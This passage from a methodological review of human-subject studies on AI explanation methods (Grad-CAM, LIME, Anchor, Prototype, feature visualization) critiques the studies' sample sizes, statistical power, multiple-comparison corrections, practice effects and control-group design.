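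This doesn't explain the result for Grad-CAM. A network given the words of the question and the Grad-CAM map reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for one given the words and a general description of the photograph. The maps evidently contained information about failures, but a person with 50 training examples may not be able to extract it. One worker who had seen explanations said the model could be looking at the right spot and still get the answer wrong. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

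### How large a benefit the study could have missed

The total of 280 workers is consistent with the preprint's figure of 14 per condition, which would give exactly 20 conditions. Three kinds of explanation in three arrangements, plus the two comparison groups, would make 11 conditions per task and 22 across both tasks, so the researchers probably left out one or two combinations.

Fourteen workers answering 50 test items each give 700 answers per condition. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same worker, the correction for clustering is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 700 answers are equivalent to about 203 independent ones. The next table shows the smallest detectable gain over feedback alone. Its values are slightly too low because the formula assumes larger groups.

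| Correlation between one worker's answers | Failure prediction | Exact-answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.02 | 8.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 0.05 | 10.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 0.10 | 13.6 points | 17.5 points |

In the middle of this range, an explanation would have had to add about 11 points to failure prediction for the study to detect it reliably, on top of the 13 that feedback had already added. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting a five-point gain in failure prediction and a 17% chance for exact answers. Raising those chances to 80% would take 74 workers per condition for failure prediction and 108 for exact answers. Combining all three kinds of explanation into one group of 42 would lower the smallest detectable gains only to about 9 points for failure prediction and 11 for exact answers, because the comparison group would still have only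 14 people.

The study therefore makes it unlikely that any of these explanations helped as much as 50 rounds of feedback, but it can't rule out a benefit half that size. For the same reason, it can't show that explanations do harm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded in the preprint that explanations made people slightly worse at predicting exact answers, but a slight difference between groups of 14 is very weak evidence, and they left that claim out of the 2018 paper.

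The researchers supported the null result by noting that the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially. However, two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one group scores 76% and another 85%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Their intervals run from about 70% to 82% and from 79% to 91%, so they overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 9-point difference is about 2.1 standard errors, which is significant (p ≈ 0.03).

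The overlap check fails because it adds the two margins of error in full, as though one group's score always came out too high when the other's came out too low. With equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches 3.92 standard errors, but a difference of 2.77 is already significant. A very large overlap does mean the difference isn't significant, so the researchers may well have reached the right conclusion. But readers need a confidence interval for the difference. Even if a group with explanations had scored the same in failure prediction as the group with feedback alone, that interval would have run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 8.

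The researchers calculated their intervals by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the data and recording how much the average varies. This accounts for clustering only if they sampled workers and kept each worker's answers together. If they sampled individual answers, the intervals are too narrow. They don't specify which they did.

Each worker also got only one question, which makes workers' scores vary more. Someone who gets "Is it raining?" will probably predict more exact answers than someone who gets "What time is it?", however well they understand the model. The correlation may therefore well have been above 0.05. Since every condition covered the same seven questions, the researchers could have removed much of this variation by comparing workers who had the same question, but each comparison would then have had only two people per condition.

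Seven questions are also a small sample of what people might ask. If the benefit of an explanation varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest detectable average gain would be about 16 points even with unlimited workers. Attention maps could help a lot with questions about objects but not with questions about the weather, and an experiment this small would be unlikely to detect the difference.

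### A later study with a different result

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, report that attention maps did help people understand models of this kind. Their in-person study used two models and two groups of ten people, one that saw attention maps and one that didn't. Each participant completed 100 trials in blocks of four, with one question each about an action, an attribute such as color, an object and a count. In every trial, both groups saw the model's five most likely answers and their probabilities. After each block, participants ranked the four trials by how well the model seemed to have done.

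The researchers then correlated these rankings with the model's actual order of accuracy on the four question types. A correlation of 1 means that participants put the types in exactly the right order. Both models were best at questions about actions and worst at counting.

| Model | Final correlation without maps | Final correlation with maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
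| Newer design, which also recognizes objects | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.000000037 |

Alipour and colleagues describe the improvement as significant for both models, although the result for the older one misses the usual 5% threshold. The p-value for the newer one seems too small for groups of ten, because the group averages would have to be about four standard deviations apart if each person counted once. The test probably treated repeated rankings by the same people as independent. Part of the gap between the groups also comes from the low score of the group without maps, which was well below the 0.757 of the corresponding group for the older model. That may be due to chance, or to the newer model being almost equally good at actions (88%) and attributes (87%), which makes those two categories hard to rank.

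Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't contradict the earlier null result, because participants in the two studies did different things. The Mechanical Turk workers predicted a hidden answer or a hidden failure for each photograph. The 2020 participants had already seen the answers when they ranked the trials, and needed only a rough sense of which kinds of question the model handled well. They could also compare all four kinds side by side, while each Mechanical Turk worker saw only one question.

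The ranking task may have favored the group with maps for a reason unrelated to prediction. Rankings were scored against the model's overall record, but in any given block the model might count correctly and get the action wrong. Participants who ranked the answers they had just seen would then lose points despite being accurate about that block. If the maps looked tidy for actions and scattered for counting, participants who went by the maps would score better. The group with maps also had to rate how helpful each map was, which probably made them study the trials more closely.

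Explanations may also help people work with a model without helping them predict it. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language*, Chandrasekaran (2019) reports evidence suggesting that people with no technical background worked more effectively with a neural network on a shared task when they had access to explanations.

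## Five explanation methods compared with the same examples left unexplained

The visual question-answering study had a suitable comparison group, which got the same feedback without explanations, but that group was too small. Hase and Bansal also compared explanations with the same examples left unexplained, and added safeguards against successful guessing. Of the five methods, one added 11.25 points on tabular data and another added 9.53 points in counterfactual tests. Both gains were statistically significant, but neither remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement may also come from practice.

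### Methods and participants

The experiment used text and tabular data, with a separate neural network for each. The text network classified one-sentence excerpts from film reviews as favorable or unfavorable and was right 81% of the time. The tabular network used facts such as a person's age, education and marital status to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time.

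Hase and Bansal tested five ways of explaining an output:

- LIME approximates the model around one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the five features in the sum with their weights.
- Anchor gives an if-then rule that almost guarantees the output, for instance that a review containing "bittersweet" is favorable.
- Prototype classes an input by its closest match among stored training examples, and shows that example and the features behind the match.
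- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips, and shows the model's score at each step.
- Composite combines LIME, Anchor and Prototype with the last step of Decision Boundary.

The Prototype method differs from the rest because it replaces the network's final layer. People in that condition therefore predicted the behavior of a slightly different model, which may have been easier or harder to anticipate.

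The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since some of the explanations involve conditional probabilities. They earned $15 an hour and took the test in person. The researchers excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with the other dataset and a new method, for a total of 39 tests.

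Five methods and two datasets give ten conditions. The researchers assigned people to these at random until each had at least three complete tests, and assigned everyone after that to Composite. They analyzed 2,166 answers, about 56 per test.

### How the two tests worked

| Step | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study 16 examples with the true answer and the model's output | No study phase |
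| 2 | Predict the output for 16 or 32 new inputs | See 16 or 32 inputs with their true answers and outputs, and predict the output for an edited version of each |
| 3 | Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations | No study phase |
| 4 | Predict the output for the inputs from step 2 again | Repeat step 2, now with explanations of the original outputs |

A method's gain is accuracy in step 4 minus accuracy in step 2. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation while answering.

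One counterfactual item started from a review saying that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, which the model classed as favorable. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes, and participants had to predict whether the output would stay the same. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, which correctly suggested that replacing "sucks" with a similar word would change little. Among participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, three of six answered correctly before seeing them and five of six afterwards.

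Anchor was less useful when an edit removed the word its rule depended on. In another review, which the model classed as favorable, that word was "bittersweet". The edited version said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction. The model classed the edited version as unfavorable, and across all methods only 7 of 13 people predicted this after seeing explanations.

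### Controls against guessing

The first control was to explain only the learning examples in the forward test and only the original inputs in the counterfactual test, so that no explanation contained the answer. The second was the baseline from step 2, when participants saw the same examples without explanations.

Third, Hase and Bansal balanced the items by model correctness, so knowing the true answers gave no advantage. They used correct and incorrect outputs of each kind equally often, so someone who always answered "over $50,000" would also score only 50%.

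Balancing also changes the size of the measured gain. Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more accurate on cases the model gets wrong and has no effect on the others. It would raise overall accuracy by five points in a balanced test, where half the outputs are wrong, but by less than two on ordinary income records, where about 17% are wrong. The balanced test better shows whether people understand the model, but its scores don't predict how well they would anticipate the model's outputs in everyday use.

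The fourth control was to require an answer for every item. An earlier experiment shows why this matters. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) had 26 students predict models' outputs on the income data and on records of released prisoners, where the model predicted whether the person would be rearrested. Students first browsed ten outputs without explanations and predicted ten random cases. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after a second. Students were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision, the main measure, counted only the cases they answered.

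Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives the approximate share of all cases that students got right. The last column adds half of the skipped cases, as though students had guessed on them and been right half the time.

| Data | Explanation | Answered | Right when answered | Right out of all cases | With coin tosses for skipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 54% |
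| Income | One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| Income | One from Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 72% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 71% |
| Rearrest | One from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 77% |
| Rearrest | One from Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 62% |

On the income data, students with an Anchor rule never gave a wrong answer, but they answered so few cases that they got no more right than students without explanations. If they had guessed the remaining cases by coin toss, they would have scored higher than the LIME group. On the rearrest data, with the same guessing, they would have scored nine points lower than students without explanations.

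Ribeiro and colleagues have good reason to care about precision, because someone who thinks they understand a model but keeps mispredicting it is worse off than someone who knows when to abstain, and Anchor rules make it clear when they apply. But a method can reach 100% precision while explaining very little. The study also didn't balance items by whether the model was correct, and every student did the round without explanations first, so they had already practiced when they saw the explanations.

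### Two significant gains out of twenty

Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers in two ways. The first table below combines forward and counterfactual tests and separates the two kinds of data. The changes are in percentage points, and the figure after ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Text (62.67% before explanations) | p | Tabular (70.74% before explanations) | p |
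|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | **.014** |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |

The second table combines the two kinds of data and separates the tests.

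| Method | Forward (69.71% before explanations) | p | Counterfactual (63.13% before explanations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** | **.032** |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 |

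The researchers conclude that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data, but the 11.25-point estimate combines the two tests, so it can't show that LIME improved each one. Even with the best methods, accuracy after explanations reached only 82% on tabular data and 66% on text, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reason for an output. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that ratings are uninformative, because the range includes an effect of five points per step, which would add up to about 30 points between the lowest rating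 and the highest.

### What 39 tests could detect

The researchers used a block bootstrap to estimate how much each result could vary by chance. This method resamples both participants and test items. Each sample draws participants at random from one condition, with all their answers, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws items the same way, so the confidence interval also reflects how much the result might have changed with different reviews or personal records.

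The bootstrap interval is only a rough guide, because the method is less reliable when it has few people to draw from. At 56 answers per test, the 179 answers behind LIME's gain on tabular data amount to about three people. Drawing three people with replacement from a pool of three leaves out at least one of them 78% of the time. A bootstrap with so few people tends to underestimate how much participants differ. Resampling the items as well can have the opposite effect, by exaggerating the noise in individual answers.

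Taken at face value, a half-width of 8.83 points means a standard error of about 4.5 points (8.83 ÷ 1.96). The smallest detectable gain is 2.80 times that, or about 12.6 points. Across both tables, the smallest detectable gain ranges from about 11 to 19 points. With LIME's interval, a method that truly added five points had about a 20% chance of a significant result, so the 18 results that weren't significant are weak evidence about whether the methods work. Hase and Bansal also advise readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals are wide, and note that other methods may help by amounts they could not measure precisely.

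The statistically significant gains also probably overstate the true gains. If LIME's true gain on tabular data were five points, the average gain among significant results from experiments this precise would be about 11.3 points, almost exactly the observed gain. LIME's benefit may well be large, but a modest benefit and some luck could have produced the same result.

LIME's result was also one of ten in its table. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .005. LIME's p-value of .014 misses that threshold, as does Prototype's .032 in the other table. If all ten effects in a table were zero and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be .014 or lower in 13% of experiments, and .032 or lower in 28%.

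This correction is strict, and LIME's result would have been significant if the researchers had named it in advance as their main comparison. But they made 20 comparisons, across five methods, two kinds of data and two tests, and chance alone would produce one false positive on average. Correcting for all 20 would be excessive because both tables use the same answers, so the comparisons overlap. Correcting for just the ten in either table is enough to make both findings non-significant.

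### Could practice explain the gains?

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round of the forward test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations", and they make a similar claim about the counterfactual test. But by the second round of the forward test, participants had also read the 16 examples twice, and in both tests they were answering items they had already thought about. Dana's group in the loan experiment gained seven points this way, though the explanations contributed nothing. The teaching paper *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education* uses the same design, one group tested before and after, to show students why such a comparison can't prove causation.

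People who retake an identical ability test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 when the second test has different items, according to the review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists remembered answers, less anxiety and greater familiarity with the task among the reasons identical items help. In the loan experiment, scores on a 32-item test would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a gain of 0.4 standard deviations would be five or six points.

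The forward tests suggest that practice mattered less here. The five changes average 0.2 points, although practice should have raised all of them. If the five estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this average runs from about −4 to 5 points, so a small practice effect is possible but a much larger one is unlikely. Participants apparently got no feedback, so repeating the items could not show them which answers had been wrong.

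In the counterfactual tests, the average gain is about 6 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 10. This average is better established than the gain for any single method, but it has two possible causes. Explanations in general may help when people can see them while answering, which Hase and Bansal suggest for Prototype and which fits the complaints about memory in the forward test. People may instead have improved through practice. A counterfactual item requires them to compare two versions of an input and judge whether the difference matters, and a second look might help with that even without an explanation. All five methods improved scores despite having little in common, and the average gain is about the size of the practice effect one would expect from research on ability tests.

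The forward result makes it less likely that practice explains the whole six points, but doesn't rule it out, because the two tests use different tasks and the gap of about six points between their averages isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06 if the estimates are independent).

Comparing the methods with one another avoids the problem, because everyone had the same amount of practice. In the counterfactual tests, Prototype gained 4.3 points more than the average of the other four methods. On tabular data, LIME gained 8.2 points more than the others. Both differences have a standard error of about 5 points and neither is significant, so the study doesn't show that either method was better than the rest.

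Hase and Bansal did address a related concern, regression to the mean. If the people who saw LIME had been unlucky in the first round, their scores would have risen anyway. They reply that the largest gains came from conditions whose first-round scores were above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of the average. They also estimated the first-round scores with a statistical model that pulls each condition's score toward the overall average, so that an unusually low start would not produce a large gain.

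This is a convincing answer about bad luck, but the adjustment can create an error in the other direction. Suppose people in one condition score 76% before explanations and 82% afterwards, and the adjustment lowers their first score to 72%. Their gain rises from 6 points to 10. That is appropriate if they scored 76% by luck, but not if they are good at the task. In their conference slides, Hase and Bansal present LIME's gain as a rise from 70.74% to 81.99%. The first figure is the average for everyone who worked with tabular data, so some of the apparent gain may reflect the ability of the few people who saw LIME.

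### A group that repeats the test unaided

The experiment lacks a group that goes through every step without seeing an explanation. Researchers in other fields sometimes use a Solomon four-group design, which also shows whether taking the first test changes the result. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* used it to evaluate a teaching unit on stress. In a forward simulation experiment, everyone would study the examples first, and the groups would then differ as follows.

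| Group | First test | Second look at the examples | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | With explanations | Yes |
| B | Yes | Without explanations | Yes |
| C | No | With explanations | Yes |
| D | No | Without explanations | Yes |

The effect of the explanations is group A's gain minus group B's, because both groups reread the examples and repeated the items. The difference between B and D in the final test measures how much people benefit from taking the test before. If explanations help A relative to B more than they help C relative to D, the first test probably taught people what to look for in an explanation. In a counterfactual experiment, the second look and the final test would be a single step.

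Groups A and B are enough to check the claim about explanations, and they keep the main advantage of testing people twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) reported that measuring people's opinions before as well as after the treatment made estimates much more precise without biasing them (discussed in *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*). Their experiments had randomly assigned comparison groups, so this result supports adding a first test to a controlled experiment but not dropping the control group.

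The spread of the counterfactual results suggests that one person's change in score has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Detecting a five-point benefit would then take about 120 people in each of two groups. Hase and Bansal could not have recruited that many for five methods, but they could have tested fewer methods. If they had divided their 39 tests between one method and an unaided group, the smallest detectable gain would have been about 12 points. That is roughly what they achieved for LIME on tabular data, but comparison with an unaided group would have ruled out practice as the cause.

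Later researchers often kept the two-round procedure without adding a group that saw the same examples unexplained. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) had far more participants, with 78, 89 and 77 people assigned to three kinds of explanation. But every group received explanations before the second round, and the paper repeats the claim that only the explanations could have caused an improvement. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, concede that this design makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity with the task. Their participants found LIME the most useful of three methods, yet it made them worse at predicting the detectors. Hong and Roth still used the two-round procedure in 2026. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) instead let participants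 edit the inputs to see how the model responded.

*MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) tested LIME again on the income data, using a similar procedure and 23 crowdworkers. People's predictions improved in 15% of cases after they saw LIME's explanations and got worse in 38%. For Anchor, the figures were 19% and 31%. A third method, which describes the model's behavior in sentences, improved predictions in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. The participants and models differed from those in the earlier study, and the percentages are imprecise with only 23 people. But the results don't support the idea that LIME reliably helps people predict a model's behavior on tabular data, even though practice may also have helped them.

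## Experts and crowdworkers predicting what activates a unit in a vision network

Hase and Bansal tested only students with some technical training, and Menon and colleagues tested only crowdworkers, so neither study can show whether training matters. Researchers based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, asked people who knew about neural networks and people who did not to predict which image activates a unit in an image-recognition network. They found no significant difference between the two groups, but only 23 people took part in the comparison. Their later experiments with hundreds of crowdworkers show more clearly how much the explanations help.

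### Synthetic and natural images

The network, Inception V1, sorts photographs into categories. It contains thousands of filters that respond to patterns such as stripes, colors or parts of objects. The researchers call each filter a unit and define its activation as its average response over the whole image.

Feature visualization is a popular way to explain a unit. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation, producing a synthetic image that is supposed to show what the unit responds to. A simpler method is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most, but these can be ambiguous. If they all show birds, the unit might respond to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Synthetic images are meant to isolate the feature that activates the unit.

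Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested both methods in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took the two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. They told participants after each trial whether they were right.

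*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass. Each square was 40% as wide as the image. The researchers placed one where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least.

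The first task is forward simulation and the second resembles counterfactual simulation, but in both, people predict a unit's activation rather than the network's final answer. Someone who could predict the activations of many individual units might still not know how the network would classify a photograph.

### How much the reference images add

The first experiment had only ten participants, but each judged 45 units with synthetic reference images, with natural ones and with none. Comparing conditions within the same person is less risky in this experiment than in the loan experiment, where a single rule applies to every case. Each trial within a condition concerned a different unit, so an explanation of one unit revealed little about the next. The same units returned in other conditions, but with new photographs. The researchers also placed trials without reference images both before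 and after the others, which reduces the influence of practice.

A second lab experiment varied the number of reference images but always showed some. The researchers later repeated the comparison of synthetic and natural images with 260 people on Mechanical Turk. They used simulated data to choose that sample size, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as the one in the lab. In the table, the figure after ± is two standard errors.

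| Task | Participants | No references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first lab experiment | 10 people familiar with neural networks | Close to 50% | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Same task, second lab experiment | 10 people familiar with neural networks, 13 others | Not tested | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Same task, online | 130 crowdworkers per condition | Not tested | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |
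| Choose between two covered copies | 50 crowdworkers per condition | 60 ± 3% | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% |

In the first lab experiment, synthetic images raised people's accuracy by roughly 30 points over having no references, and natural images raised it by about 40. In the online experiment, the gap between the two methods was 19 points. A study that compared synthetic images only with a no-reference condition would have shown a large benefit from feature visualization, but not that natural images helped more.

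In the task with covered copies, the benefit of synthetic images shrank to seven points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). Synthetic images had no clear advantage over natural images, a mixture of both, or natural images with everything blurred except the most important part. The intervals are wide enough that synthetic images could be about five points better or worse than natural ones.

Some of the seven-point gain may have little to do with the unit. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture. If the reference images only led people to look at the photograph more carefully, they could have raised accuracy by three points without helping anyone learn what the unit responds to.

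The groups were also screened differently. People with reference images had to answer every trial in a practice block correctly, and the researchers replaced those who needed more than five attempts. People without reference images didn't have to pass, because their practice trials had no obvious answer. Despite random assignment, this rule may have removed more of the weaker participants from the groups with reference images. The group without them also had a shorter session, averaging about three and a half minutes instead of six and a half, and was paid less. A better control group would have passed the same practice test with reference images, then done the main trials without them.

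The experiment covered 18 units, and performance varied a lot between them. If the benefit of reference images had a standard deviation of 15 points across units, the experiment could not reliably detect an average gain below about 10 points for units in general, even with unlimited participants. The seven-point gain is therefore good evidence about these 18 units but weaker evidence about the rest of the network.

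### More units and harder photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) planned the number of units before the number of people. In a pilot, the difference in accuracy between two networks had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across units. They decided that a difference of ten points would matter in practice and calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect it with 95% power at a 1% significance level. They settled on 84, with 30 people judging each unit. The full study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 crowdworkers on 767 units in nine networks.

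People scored about 80% with natural images for all nine networks. Natural images worked better than synthetic ones for every network tested with both, so the earlier result was probably not specific to Inception V1 or to a few units. Newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than Inception V1, which dates from 2014.

For two of the networks, the researchers made the choice slightly harder. They kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation, paired with similarly less extreme ones at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply with natural images and almost to 50% with synthetic ones. People who score 80% on the easy version can therefore recognize what activates a unit most strongly, but they may have little idea how it responds to the great majority of photographs.

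None of these large comparisons included a group without useful reference images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested such a group for two of the nine networks. They kept the images that activated a unit least but replaced those that activated it strongly with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to.

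| Network | Original accuracy | With uninformative images (95% interval) | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% (58.1–62.0%) | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% (51.3–55.9%) | 26 points |

People could apparently find the answer by elimination. If one of the new photographs resembled the images that activated the unit least, the other had to be correct. Three participants in the lab experiments had already described the least activating images as important to their decisions. The original scores therefore overstate what people learned from the strongly activating images, though it is debatable whether elimination counts as a shortcut, since knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of understanding it.

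Colin and colleagues also argue that the control reverses the ranking of the two networks, because ViT-B/32 has the larger remaining gain, but this is less certain. Their intervals come from a test that treats each person's 40 answers as independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between a person's answers, the 60.0% for ResNet-50 is still clearly above chance, but the 53.6% for ViT-B/32 is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.07). The remaining gains differ by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points from the uncertainty in the two control scores alone.

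In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph that activates a given feature, so people couldn't answer by elimination. They analyzed answers to this task and to a second one, in which people described features in words, from 377 participants recruited on Prolific. On a scale where 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with average activation, the scores for six networks ranged from 71 to 86. However, people don't click at random and might score above 50 by clicking on the most prominent object, just as the simple rule about objects scored 63% in the task with covered copies. Researchers could measure how much this habit contributes to the score by including a group that sees the photograph but no explanation. The 2025 thesis *Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment with such a control group, which compared newer kinds of synthetic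 image on a version of the task with covered copies.

### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean an expert in machine learning, in the domain or in the explanation method. In the loan experiment, a data scientist may know how neural networks learn, a loan officer knows which borrowers tend to default, and an analyst who has read hundreds of weighted lists knows how to interpret them. One person may have all three kinds of expertise, but each could affect the results differently.

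The experts in the second lab experiment knew about machine learning, and most had heard of or used feature visualization. Lay participants heard a simpler explanation of the task, which described strongly activating images as a computer program's "favorite images". The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both did better with natural images.

With ten experts and 13 lay people, the smallest difference the study could detect is about 1.2 standard deviations. Each person answered 160 main trials, so chance alone would make individual scores vary by more than three points. The study would therefore have missed a difference of less than about four points, and probably larger ones, since people also differ in ability. The results show that lay people can do the task, but they don't rule out a modest advantage for experts.

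The evidence on the effect of experience with feature visualization is even weaker. Borowski and colleagues divided the experts by how well they knew the method. Accuracy with synthetic images fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with it in the second, and some subgroups contained only one person. In the task with covered copies, the "experts" were two of the researchers who had designed it. They scored one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, but they had seen the same photographs several times. Their scores are useful as a rough upper limit on performance but provide almost no evidence of how other experts would do.

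Crowdworkers tested online scored lower than people tested in the lab, especially with synthetic images. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the online version was also shorter and used a narrower set of units. Comparing lay people with experts in the lab is better, and there the two groups performed about equally well.

None of these comparisons tested domain expertise, because the photographs showed animals, objects and scenes that almost everyone can recognize. Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies may be able to use larger groups of lay people instead of selected experts. That is reasonable for everyday photographs, but it doesn't follow for chest X-rays, where a lay person might not see the feature an explanation highlights.

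Domain knowledge could also make an explanation more or less helpful. A loan officer may understand at once why a model combines income and debt, whereas a crowdworker has to memorize the rule. But the loan officer may already predict the model well without an explanation, so it would help her less. She may also be more tempted than a crowdworker to answer with her own judgment of the borrower.

### What a study with twelve experts can detect

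Crowdworkers are available in large numbers, so researchers can randomly assign them to many conditions and repeat an experiment that gives a surprising result. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that other researchers can add new conditions without rerunning the old ones. That saves money but loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people recruited in another year may differ from the original participants.

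*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a language model instead of people to predict which of two images activates a feature more, with 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network. This solves the problem of sample size, but the results measure how well a language model uses the explanations, and people may use them differently.

Professionals have the knowledge and habits of the people who would use the explanations, but researchers can seldom recruit many of them. Suppose the bank can spare 12 loan officers. The table again uses an assumed accuracy of about 60% and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers. It adds the assumption that the true benefit of the explanations varies between officers with a standard deviation of five points, and it corrects for the small number of people.

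| Design | Smallest detectable gain, 32 items per test | Smallest detectable gain, 128 items per test |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of six, tested once | 25 points | 21 points |
| Two groups of six, tested before and after, one without explanations | 24 points | 14 points |
| All twelve tested with and without explanations | 12 points | 7 points |

A comparison of two groups of six people will rarely detect a gain of five or ten points. Adding a first test barely helps when each test has 32 items, because one officer's score changes by about 12 points between tests by chance alone. More items reduce that noise, so long tests are more worthwhile with a dozen professionals than with a few hundred crowdworkers, provided the officers have the time and don't get tired.

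Testing all twelve officers in both conditions is much more sensitive, but if everyone does the test without explanations first, the gain includes the effect of practice. The bank could avoid this as the unit experiments did, by giving each officer several loan models, some explained and some not, in random order. An explanation of one model would then reveal little about the others, and practice would affect both conditions equally. The bank would have to rotate which models it explained across officers, so that the explained ones weren't easier to predict to begin with. The figures in the last row are the best case, because differences between the models would add noise.

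Even a perfectly run study of this kind couldn't reliably detect a five-point gain. It could still show that an explanation helps professionals a great deal, or that a large benefit found among crowdworkers is absent among professionals.

### What professionals do with explanations at work

Studies with professionals often measure something other than prediction, such as trust, and people can trust a model whose outputs they can't predict. For example, Kumarakulasinghe and colleagues (2020), cited by Borowski and colleagues, evaluated LIME on clinical models and reported fairly high trust and reliance among their expert participants.

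Two experiments on fraud detection measured people's decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked professional fraud analysts to review real transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with a model's score, or the data and score with an explanation from LIME or one of two other methods. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made their decisions less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

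Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, changed this experiment to match the analysts' real working conditions more closely. They found no evidence that the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The first experiment had already used real analysts, real transactions and a working model, so recruiting the right people was not enough to establish whether the explanations helped.

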